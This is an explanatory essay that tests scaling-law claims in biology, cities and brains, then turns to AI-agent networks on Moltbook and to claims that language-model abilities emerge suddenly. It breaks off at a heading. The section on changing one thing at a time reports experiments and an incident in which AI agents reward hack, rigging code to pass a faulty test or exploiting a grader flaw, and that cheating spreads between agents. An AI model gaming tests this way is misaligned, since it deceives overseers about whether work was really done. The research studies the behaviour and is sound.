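Researchers also dispute the optimality argument. In *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2* (2020), Levernier and colleagues argued that the exponent of 2 is not special in two or more dimensions, although Lévy walks in general can still search efficiently. In *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries* (2026), Caramês, Matos and colleagues, including Viswanathan, defend the original result for a closely related problem, in the limit where the searcher restarts extremely close to its last target. They acknowledge that no one has yet rigorously proved the result for the foraging problem itself in two or more dimensions.

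*Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes* (Guinard and Korman, 2020) considers a different case, a searcher that moves in a finite two-dimensional area and can detect targets only when it pauses. It proves that an exponent of 2 works well for both large and small targets, while every other exponent fails for one or the other. In November 2026, *Intermittent Cauchy walks enable optimal 3D search across target shapes and sizes* (Stromieri, Natale and Korman) extended this result to three dimensions for a wide range of target shapes. These proofs give a rigorous reason why an exponent of 2 could be useful, but they apply to searchers that face unpredictable targets and can't detect them while moving.

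Even a real Lévy pattern is not necessarily a search strategy. Reynolds (2018), in *Current status and future directions of Lévy walk research*, accepts that many organisms move in patterns resembling Lévy walks, but attributes these patterns to a wide range of causes. Albatrosses might produce them as a by-product of following smells, and wind-blown seeds also produce them. He compares this history with that of self-organized criticality, which also had good examples in biology but turned out to be less general than promised.

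### Metabolic rate and body mass

Larger animals use more energy at rest, but less per kilogram. In 1932 Max Kleiber studied 13 kinds of mammal and found that metabolic rate B rose roughly as the 3/4 power of body mass M. An older argument predicted 2/3, because an animal at rest loses heat mainly through its skin, and the surface area of a body of fixed shape grows as the 2/3 power of its volume. The difference is modest over a narrow range of masses, but if mass increases a thousandfold, metabolic rate rises 178-fold under the 3/4 law and 100-fold under the 2/3 law.

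In *A General Model for the Origin of Allometric Scaling Laws in Biology* (1997), West, Brown and Enquist derived 3/4 from the branching network that carries blood. In outline:

1. Capillaries are the same size in all mammals, so metabolic rate is proportional to their number, N.
2. Each vessel splits into n smaller ones. To supply a three-dimensional body, each generation of vessels is shorter than the last by a factor of n^(1/3), which makes the main artery N^(1/3) times as long as a capillary.
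3. The total cross-section of the vessels stays the same at each split, so it is proportional to N throughout the network.
4. The volume of blood is roughly this cross-section times the length of the largest vessels, which gives N · N^(1/3), or N^(4/3).
5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass.

Therefore M ∝ N^(4/3), and B ∝ N ∝ M^(3/4), so an animal with 16 times the mass should have eight times the metabolic rate. Few universality claims have such an explicit mechanism. West and Brown (2005) also applied the approach to plants, growth and mitochondria in *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems*.

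Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001), in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, doubted that the exponent was 3/4. They used 2/3 as the null hypothesis and re-analysed the main data sets. The exponent was 0.668 for the 357 mammal species lighter than 10 kilograms, 0.710 for all 391 mammal species, and 0.666 for 398 bird species.

The classic studies also turned out to depend on one another, so what looked like several confirmations was partly the same result repeated. Samuel Brody's influential list of 67 mammals contained 32 artificial data points, most of which came from earlier equations. Axel Hemmingsen, whose work later authors cited as evidence that the law was universal, drew his line for mammals with a slope of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had found that value, rather than fitting the line to data.

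Dodds and colleagues found the existing derivations of 3/4 unconvincing because of the assumptions they required. They suspected that the exponent changed with body mass, and didn't propose a 2/3 law as a replacement. Others also criticized the network theory, and Brown, West and Enquist replied in 2005 that two of these critics had misread the paper and made serious mistakes.

In *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (2010), Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the relation for mammals bends upwards on log-log axes, even after they allowed for body temperature. They fitted a curve of the form

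log B = a + b · log M + c · (log M)²

whose local exponent, b + 2c · log M, rises with mass because c is positive. As *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014) notes, curvature explains why researchers find different exponents when they study different ranges of mass. Eight of Kleiber's 13 mammals weighed more than 10 kilograms, and he got a number near 3/4. Most of the species that Dodds and colleagues studied were small, and they got a number near 2/3.

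The curvature was also a problem for the network theory. Savage, Deeds and Fontana had shown in *Sizing up allometric scaling theory* (2008) that the model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large animals. In small vessels, friction matters more and the total cross-section grows at each split, so the model predicts about 0.81 over the actual range of mammals. The model's local exponent falls towards 3/4 as animals get larger, whereas the measured one rises. Kolokotrones and colleagues suggested changes to the model that could make its curve bend the right way. The network may still be part of the explanation, but deriving 3/4 was weaker support for the theory than it had seemed, because the accepted exponent depended on which animals people had measured.

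### Output and city size

Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, proposed similar laws for cities. Some quantity y, such as wages or patents, grows with population x as

y = B · x^β

They found a β of about 1.12 for total wages in American cities and 1.27 for patents, but only 0.77 for the number of petrol stations. A β above 1 means that output grows faster than population. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* also uses 1.12, for the economic output of American cities, which implies that doubling the population raises output per person by about 9 percent. The proposed explanation was that people in larger cities have more contacts with one another, and similar exponents were expected in every country.

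Measuring how output scales with a city's population requires a definition of a city, and the choice of boundary can make output appear to grow faster than population. For example, if everyone works and produces the same amount, a city with 1 million residents and 260,000 commuters from outside its official boundary produces 12.6 times as much as a town of 100,000 with no commuters. The city has only ten times as many residents, so the scaling exponent β appears to be 1.10 even though nobody there is more productive.

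Arcaute and colleagues tested how much boundaries matter in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015). They built thousands of alternative maps of the cities of England and Wales by varying the minimum population density and the share of commuters a place needed to count as part of a city. Most quantities grew in proportion to population on whichever map they used. Where the relation wasn't proportional, the exponent varied considerably between maps.

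The statistical assumptions also mattered. The standard method fits a line to the logarithms, which gives a town of 20,000 the same weight as London and assumes that the scatter around the line is equally wide for both. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão et al., 2016) compared five models of the scatter on 15 data sets. Some models treated each patent or unit of income as the product of a person in one of the cities, which gives the largest cities far more influence. Whether β differed from 1 often depended on the model.

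Bettencourt and Lobo replied to the doubts about Europe in *Urban scaling in Europe* (2016), using a standard definition of cities based on where people live and work. They accepted that single countries have too few cities for strong conclusions. When they adjusted for national differences and pooled several countries, output again grew faster than population. The pattern therefore has support, at least for economic output in some urban systems, but researchers who use different city boundaries or a different error model may not find it.

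Altmann, who worked with Leitão on these tests, argues that disputes over statistical laws persist mainly because researchers use different methods, models and interpretations, and less because of new findings. This fits the dispute over cities well but fits the one over albatrosses less well, where the conclusions changed after researchers found that the original data included time on the nest and after later studies used GPS.

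The proposed cause has only partly held up. In *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (2019), Keuschnigg and colleagues used Swedish population registers to separate the effect of living in a large city from differences in who lives there. Social interactions could account for only about half of the scaling of wages. Much of the rest came from productive people moving to large cities, and such moves cannot raise output everywhere at once.

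A scaling law found by comparing cities may not predict what happens when one city grows. Depersin and Barthelemy studied traffic delays in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014 in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (2018). The pooled data gave a nonlinear scaling law, but individual cities did not follow it as their populations changed, and a city's delays depended on its history as well as its size. Predicting the effect of enlarging a particular system, whether a city or a collection of AI agents, requires data that follow such systems as they grow.

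### Critical avalanches in the brain

Beggs and Plenz (2003), in *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits*, placed slices of rat cortex on grids of electrodes and recorded bursts of electrical activity. They divided time into bins a few milliseconds long and defined an avalanche as a run of active bins with an empty bin on either side. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with a density exponent of about 3/2.

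A branching process predicts that number. Suppose each active site activates σ others on average. If σ is below 1, an avalanche that starts at one site has an average total size of

1 + σ + σ² + ... = 1 / (1 − σ)

which is 10 when σ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At σ = 1 the average becomes infinite, and the theory gives density exponents of 3/2 for size and 2 for duration. Beggs and Plenz estimated σ to be close to 1. They and others proposed that the brain keeps itself near this critical point, where models suggest that a network transmits information especially well.

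As with the albatrosses, the result depends on how researchers divide a continuous record into events. Wider time bins merge neighbouring avalanches and change the exponent. In *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?* (2010), Touboul and Destexhe found that apparent power laws in brain recordings changed with the threshold for counting activity and failed stricter goodness-of-fit tests. Random signals without any criticality produced similar straight lines on log-log plots.

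Defenders moved to more demanding evidence, such as relations between exponents and avalanches of different durations whose average shapes fall on one curve. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2017) then showed that a non-critical model can reproduce much of this evidence too. In one version, the units share a fluctuating rate of activity but never influence one another, so there is nothing like a branching process. When the rate is high, many units happen to fire and the avalanche continues, and when it drops, the avalanche ends.

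Fontenele and colleagues replied with *Criticality between cortical states* (2019), which examined rat cortex as it moved between more and less synchronized activity. The exponent relation held at an intermediate level of synchronization, where they located a phase transition. The exponents differed from those of the simple branching process, so even if the brain is critical, Beggs and Plenz may have matched it to the wrong universality class. Destexhe and Touboul answered in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (2021) that two non-critical systems passed the same tests.

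*Cortical Circuit Dynamics Are Homeostatically Tuned to Criticality In Vivo* (Ma and colleagues, 2019) tests the mechanism more directly. The researchers recorded from the visual cortex of rats for nine days and blocked the vision of one eye. The signs of criticality broke down and then returned within about two days, as self-tuning predicts. But the signs were again avalanche statistics, so the brain may have been restoring some other property that affects those statistics.

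Another position is that the cortex operates near a critical point but not at it. Most recordings capture only a tiny fraction of the neurons, which distorts simple estimates of σ. Wilting and Priesemann corrected for this in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2018) and obtained values of about 0.98 for the cortex of rats, cats and monkeys. At that value, activity can persist in the network for hundreds of milliseconds, but the average avalanche size is about 50 activations, whereas at a critical point it would diverge.

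Hengen and Shew (2025), in *Is criticality a unified setpoint of brain function?*, make the broadest recent case for the hypothesis. They reviewed 140 data sets from studies published between 2003 and 2024 and concluded that a long-running disagreement over the results came from a methodological choice unrelated to the brain's dynamics. This may well explain why laboratories reported conflicting exponents, but it doesn't answer the objection that non-critical systems can produce matching ones. Experiments that disturb the brain seem more likely to settle that question than further surveys of avalanches.

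The table summarizes the four disputes.

| Claim | What failed | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging animals move in Lévy flights with an exponent of 2 | Data: nest time counted as flight. Fit: straight lines without proper alternatives. Unit: results depend on what counts as a turn. Mechanism: many processes give the same pattern | Truncated Lévy-like movement in some individuals and habitats, and proofs that an exponent of 2 suits certain kinds of search |
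| Metabolic rate follows the 3/4 power of mass | Data: artificial points. Fit: the relation for mammals is curved. Mechanism: the standard network model bends the wrong way | Metabolic rate rises less than in proportion to mass, with an exponent often between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| Urban output grows faster than population | Fit: results depend on the model of scatter. Unit: results depend on city boundaries. Mechanism: migration explains part of the effect | Higher output per person in larger cities in several urban systems |
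| The brain operates at a critical point | Fit: some power laws fail stricter tests. Unit: results depend on bins and thresholds. Mechanism: non-critical systems give the same signatures | Avalanches over a wide range of sizes, and evidence that the cortex is at least close to critical |

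## Checking for the pattern in networks of AI agents

Researchers can now measure some populations of AI agents directly, so arguments about them no longer have to rely on evidence from brains, cities or albatrosses. An AI agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as posting messages or running code, with little human direction. The largest public record of agents interacting comes from Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026 and copies the layout of Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, while people are officially only allowed to watch.

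### Who controls the accounts

Within days of its launch, Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. According to its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned all these accounts, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check that an account was an AI, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending a simple web request.

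De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only 46,690 accounts, about 3 percent of the total, posted or commented in the first 12 days. They argue that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. That is probably right, but an owner can shape thousands of comments with one instruction. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, therefore describe the site as a hybrid of humans and AI. If an owner gives 88 accounts the same instructions, those accounts are far from independent, which weakens any statistical test on them.

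### Which patterns lasted

In the first version of their paper, from February, De Marzo and Garcia reported that the number of comments per post had a power-law tail with a density exponent of 1.72 for posts with at least 100 comments. Studies of human Reddit users had found exponents of 1.7 to 1.9, so a reader could easily have concluded that humans and AI agents obey the same law.

The October version covers eight months, about 185,000 active agents and 19.6 million comments. Over this longer period, a lognormal or a power law with a cut-off fits the tail better than a pure power law. So one of the closest matches with Reddit held only for the launch period. De Marzo and Garcia excluded the 0.8 percent of posts that bots had flooded with about 10 million comments, roughly half of all those stored. That was sensible, but posts with very many comments make up the tail, so a different spam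 filter could change its shape.

A difference from Reddit proved more durable than the similarity. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook they grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion ten times as large has only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and Garcia tested four explanations:

| Possible explanation | What they found |
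|---|---|
| Large discussions attract more downvotes | Downvotes are 0.31% of all votes, and subtracting them leaves the exponent at 0.79 |
| Votes follow the author's reputation | Among authors of similar standing, the exponent is still between 0.67 and 0.91 |
| Comments keep arriving after the votes stop | When posts are compared at the same age, the exponent is about 0.67 |
| Arguments attract replies but few votes | Discussions with more disagreement than agreement have a slightly higher exponent (0.79) than friendly ones (0.75) |

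None of them accounts for the gap. De Marzo and Garcia call it a genuine regularity of AI collectives with an unknown mechanism. Attributing it to AI collectives in general seems too broad, since all the data come from one site, and the gap may come from how Moltbook's agents receive posts or cast votes. Data from a second agent platform with different voting rules would help determine whether the gap is specific to Moltbook.

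### A test the theory could fail

The February version also suggested that discussions on Moltbook resemble a critical branching process, like the one proposed for avalanches in the brain, with each comment attracting one reply on average. As evidence, De Marzo and Garcia found that a thread's depth (the length of its longest chain of replies) and its width (the largest number of comments at any one level) are roughly inversely proportional after both are divided by the square root of the number of comments.

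That relation requires only that depth times width be about n, and many threads satisfy it without being critical. Examples include a post with 100 direct replies, which has a depth of 1 and a width of 100, and a single chain of 100 replies, which has a depth of 100 and a width of 1.

More specifically, the theory predicts that the depth and width of a thread with n comments should both grow as n^0.5. In a critical process, the number of comments at each level averages one per thread. The chance that a thread reaches level d falls roughly as 1/d, so the threads that do reach it have about d comments there. A thread of depth d therefore has about d levels with about d comments each, which makes n roughly d².

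In the October version, depth grows with the number of comments n as about n^0.1, and width as about n^1.1. A critical thread with 100 times as many comments would be ten times as deep and ten times as wide, but on Moltbook it is about 1.6 times as deep and 160 times as wide. Width can't outgrow the number of comments forever, so the exponent of 1.1 can hold only over a limited range. The measured exponents are close to 0 and 1, the values they would have if every agent replied to the original post. At launch, about 70 percent of posts had no replies to comments.

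This is a good example of how to check an imported argument. The theory predicts both exponents in advance, with no adjustable parameters, and a simple rival predicts quite different ones. The data could therefore have counted against the theory, and they did, even though De Marzo and Garcia had proposed the resemblance themselves. Anyone arguing that Moltbook sits at a critical point, where one comment can set off a cascade of any size, would first have to explain the measured exponents.

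### Universal mechanisms or a shared feed

De Marzo and Garcia are less strict about how attention fades. For each post they calculate

γ(t) = N(t) / N(t − Δt) − 1

where N(t) is the number of comments by age t and Δt is half an hour, and then average over posts. This growth rate falls as about 1/t, as earlier researchers had found on Twitter. They take the match to suggest "universal mechanisms" that don't depend on the type of site or on whether its users are human.

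But many kinds of behaviour give the same slope. Suppose a post gains comments at a steady rate, so that attention doesn't fade. Then N(t) is proportional to t, and γ(t) is Δt/(t − Δt). The total grows by 11 percent in the half hour before the post is five hours old, and by 1 percent in the half hour before it is 50 hours old, so γ(t) again falls roughly as 1/t. Steady and fading interest differ more in the height of this curve than in its slope.

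Another explanation is that the sites share a design. Moltbook, like Reddit, shows its users ranked lists of posts, and a post that drops down the list loses readers, whether they are people or AI agents. An accidental experiment in May and June 2026 showed how much a list can affect its users. Agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis, and they used them to pass one another answers. Nearly all the tools for finding pages were missing, which left only a list of recent edits, newest first.

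*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) models how 1,201 of these accounts chose where to write. In the model, a newcomer starts a new page 26 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. This rule is enough to produce a heavy tail. The model predicts that 8.4 percent of pages attract at least ten accounts and 0.5 percent attract at least 40. The real figures were 9.7 and 0.7 percent. Every edit moves a page back to the top of the list, so busy pages stay visible.

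Preferential attachment would also produce a heavy tail, but the data let De Marzo and colleagues distinguish it from the effect of visibility. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, those with ten recent lines were about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as those with one. Among equally visible pages, more past writers made little difference beyond the first few. The agents were responding to what they saw on the list, and popularity mattered mainly because it kept a page there.

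"Universal mechanisms" is a poor default explanation when the sites already share a known cause, though none of this proves that Moltbook's feed causes its patterns. If Moltbook showed some agents posts in random order and attention still faded in the same way, the case for universal mechanisms would be much stronger. Some evidence also suggests that agents and people differ in their underlying behaviour. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents copied their neighbours more often than human participants did, and how much an agent copied was only weakly related to its performance.

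### What the global statistics miss

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote about 115,000 comments. The network's overall structure resembles that of human social networks. A few agents produce most of the activity, and the fitted power law has a density exponent of 1.70. The average distance between two agents is 2.91 steps, and an agent's contacts often reply to one another.

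The conversations look quite different from those on human networks. On Moltbook, 93.5 percent of comments received no reply. When one agent replied to another, the other replied back in only about 20 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 70 percent on some human networks. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 percent of all messages, and seven templates, including advertisements for a cryptocurrency, made up 16 percent of everything on the site. Holtz notes that short paths and heavy tails also arise in networks that aren't social at all. Someone who checked only these global statistics would have missed the differences between Moltbook's conversations and those on a human forum.

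Hou and Ji also found that Moltbook resembles human networks in one way and differs in others. Their network, with 17,417 accounts and 161,320 links, lies close to a line that relates the number of accounts to the number of links in human networks, but its links are much more often one-way and attention is more concentrated. They infer from the line that Moltbook's interactions grow at a human-like rate as the site grows. Their data can't show this because they come from a single morning, when an account had about nine outgoing links on average, which is unremarkable. The studies of city growth also show the risk of inferring how one system grows from a comparison between systems.

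How a study defines a link also affects its results. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) report that about 1 percent of links go both ways, a twentieth of Holtz's figure. They could collect only comments made directly on posts, whereas Holtz also had replies to comments.

Price and colleagues are also careful to describe inequality mostly with simple measures, such as the 97 percent of upvotes that went to the top 1 percent of accounts, rather than rely on fitted exponents. They also don't treat a striking pattern as proof of its usual explanation. The first quarter of accounts to arrive averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. The rich getting richer could explain this gap, but the late arrivals had less time to collect votes, and the early ones may have had more skilled owners or help from the site.

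### From heavy tails to claims of danger

De Marzo and Garcia draw one conclusion about risk from the shape of the distributions. They write that Moltbook has no epidemic threshold because its structure is scale-free, so misinformation can persist indefinitely and reach every agent through the hubs. The threshold vanishes only if the second moment of the number of contacts per agent keeps growing with the network. But they fitted distributions of comments per post, posts per community and subscribers per community, not contacts per agent. They also kept the claim in October, when they no longer had a clean power law for comments. Their argument therefore doesn't establish that misinformation spreads easily on Moltbook, though it may well do so.

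Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) measured contacts in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*. They used 1.5 million comments to build a network of about 40,000 accounts, with a link from each commenter to the author of the post. They fitted a power law to the number of different accounts that had commented on each account's posts, and got a density exponent of 1.53 with a lower cutoff of 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the fitted curve and the data was 0.19. For 40,000 values, the usual 5 percent threshold for rejecting a fit is about 1.36/√40,000, or 0.007, and lower still when the exponent is estimated from the same data.

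The fitted law misses both the middle and the top of the distribution. Under it, the median account would have between two and four commenters, depending on whether the calculation treats the counts as whole numbers, but the real median is six. The law also implies that at least 700 accounts should have more than 1,031 commenters, but 1,031 is the maximum in the data. Sodano and colleagues concede that the network is not strictly scale-free, but they still compare their exponent with the usual range of 2 to 3 and infer that Moltbook is even more unequal than human networks. That inference depends on the fit, so it should be rejected too.

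Their main result survives, because it comes from a simulation on the real network. They deleted accounts and measured how large the biggest connected group remained, as a share of its original size:

| Accounts removed | At random | Most commented-on first | Most active commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

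Removing a fifth of the accounts leaves at most 80 percent, so random removal did almost no damage beyond the deletions themselves. Removing the busiest commenters broke the network apart. Very unequal numbers of links can produce this contrast even if they don't follow a power law. In the simulation, the accounts that commented most mattered more for connectivity than those that attracted the most attention, which doesn't follow from the theory of hubs.

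Whether the contrast is harmful depends on what the connections do. In a power grid, a part that loses its connection loses its electricity. On Moltbook, a link records only that one account once commented on another's post. Agents find posts through the site's lists, so two agents in separate fragments could still read each other's posts. The simulation doesn't show that any agent would stop working or that anyone would be harmed.

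Some of the accounts holding the network together were probably spam bots. One account wrote about 121,000 comments, 8 percent of the total, while the median account wrote one. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports that removing bots from Moltbook data cut the average size of a discussion group from 9.9 agents to 5.5. Deleting such accounts might both fragment the network and improve the site.

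Fragmentation is useful if the fear is that harmful instructions will spread from agent to agent. Suspending the busiest 1 percent of commenters, about 400 accounts, would cut a quarter of the network off from its largest group, so the same table could be used to argue, reassuringly, that the spread could be contained. Fragility would be dangerous in a system where agents depended on one another's work, for instance if a few of them assigned tasks to all the rest, but Moltbook isn't such a system.

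### Changing one thing at a time

An early simulation shows how much researchers can learn by rerunning agents under altered conditions. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, to simulate agents joining a social network one at a time. Each new agent saw a shuffled list of the existing members, giving each member's random three-character name and number of friends, and chose whom to connect to.

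When the list showed each member's number of friends, a handful of members collected nearly all the links. When it hid those numbers, the network still had a broad distribution of degrees, although it should have been random because the agents had no information to guide their choices. GPT-3.5 preferred certain letter sequences, so members with names it favored became hubs. De Marzo and colleagues then reshuffled the names at every step so that no member kept a favored one. After this change, the network was random when the numbers were hidden and looked scale-free, with a density exponent of about 1.93, when they were visible.

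Someone who saw only the broad distribution from the second run might have credited it to preferential attachment, but a quirk of one model's vocabulary caused it. Even the last run is not a clean confirmation. The set-up copies the Barabási–Albert model, in which strictly proportional attachment gives an exponent of 3, so these agents were probably following some other rule.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, applied the same approach to reward hacking, a behaviour that matters directly for safety. In 17 experiments, agents received programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. They were told not to rig their code to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

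Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. No agent had more than six neighbours to copy from, so cheating spread without the hubs that arguments from scale-free networks rely on.

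The comparison between 44 and 2 percent is not fully controlled, because which agents had cheating neighbours depended on how the cheating had already spread. Some agents cheated without any example to copy. In a separate test, 14 percent did so after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when they saw no earlier work. Better causal evidence comes from smaller experiments in which Vaid gave otherwise identical agents different records of a teammate's work. Adding to the record one cheat the system had marked as accepted raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent in one model, GPT-4.1.

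Because Vaid could edit the record, the experiments also show what drives and slows the spread. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway, perhaps because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in view and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, though, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. A developer could not have worked out from any Moltbook exponent that warnings should come before the system accepts work.

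These results don't establish a general law of agent networks either. All the large networks used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, tested outside the networks, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, and Vaid tested only one kind of programming task.

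Similar episodes have happened outside controlled experiments. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. After they had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. In such cases, it is harder to tell how much of the cheating comes from contact between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that, in one case, agents were unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A map of who was connected to whom can't show whether agents picked up a tendency from one another or gathered in one place because they already shared it.

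## Judging claims that abilities appear suddenly with scale

Some arguments about AI risk apply the idea of a phase transition to a single model. If language models can gain abilities without warning as they grow, a developer who tests a small model and finds nothing dangerous has learned little about the next, larger one. Steinhardt made a general version of this argument in January 2022 in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, part of a series named "More Is Different for AI" after Anderson's essay. He argued that anyone who forecasts AI by extending trends should expect larger systems to do things that no earlier trend suggested.

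Steinhardt's evidence was a list of four changes. Cheaper storage made machine learning practical by about 1995, and faster computers did the same for very deep neural networks by about 2015. In 2020 GPT-3 was able to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2021 researchers described grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later (in one case after about 100 times as many training steps) begins to solve new ones. Because the gaps between these dates shrink, Steinhardt inferred that trends would break more and more often, though he conceded in a footnote that his list probably suffered from selection and recency bias. The list also mixes different kinds of change, since cheaper storage affected what researchers could afford to try, and only the last two examples concern what happens as one kind of model grows or trains for longer.

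### How a measure can create a jump

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the claim its standard form in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A common example, which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) repeat in a survey, is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

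Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such a jump can come from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the chance of success on an answer of L tokens is

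p^L

For ten tokens, steady progress on each one produces a steep rise in perfect answers:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact success on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves. It also removes the jump from the addition example. If every answer had three digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent would mean the models got 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. That is a gain of about 19 points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and 13 points per doubling after that, so progress on single digits slowed.

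Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 can produce a perfect ten-token answer, but it has a 91 percent chance of producing none in a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for the GPT-3 family, even the smallest models did better than chance at arithmetic. They found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. They also created an apparent emergent ability in image models, where nobody had reported one, by defining a harsh enough score.

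*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a Stanford HAI article about this work, draws too reassuring a conclusion under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, a cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if one step fails. For such a task, the rise from 0.11 to 0.60 is a real rise in danger, and the smooth curve underneath only makes it possible to predict. To predict it, a developer would have to know the steps in advance and measure each one, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues already knew which tasks to re-score.

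Berti and colleagues add that scores that give partial credit can be poor measures of ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, a score that counts wrong digits rates the answer as nearly correct, although it is off by 7,000. They also point out that Wei and colleagues had already found a few tasks, including some translation and modular arithmetic, where performance jumped even with partial credit.

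### Thresholds that survive smooth measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, defended a version of emergence that depends less on scoring. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

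On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were sets of exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained on the two sets of exam questions when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

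They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth. This score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives a random option 100 percent probability has an average score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it instead gives each option 25 percent, its score falls to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right option. Havlík concludes that the dispute is about how well a measure reflects mastery of the task, and not only about whether the measure is continuous.

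The threshold is more a bend in the curve than a jump, because scores climb gradually once the loss falls below it. The value of 2.2 is not a universal constant, since it depends on the training text and how that text is split into tokens, both of which Du and colleagues kept fixed. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a different task, recalling an earlier sequence. Models of several sizes acquired one part of this ability at a loss of about 0.065, except for the smallest, which acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher. Berti and colleagues also cite a counterexample, in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

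Thresholds in the loss help a forecaster only if the forecaster knows where they are. A developer worried about an ability that no model has yet shown doesn't know its threshold, and can't tell from flat, chance-level scores how close models are to it.

Larger surveys have found fewer sharp changes. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang examined two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, and found no sudden transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is good evidence that average performance across the field rises gradually, but weaker evidence about any one family of models, because pooling models with different designs and training data would blur jumps that happen at different sizes.

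### From a critical size to a rising probability

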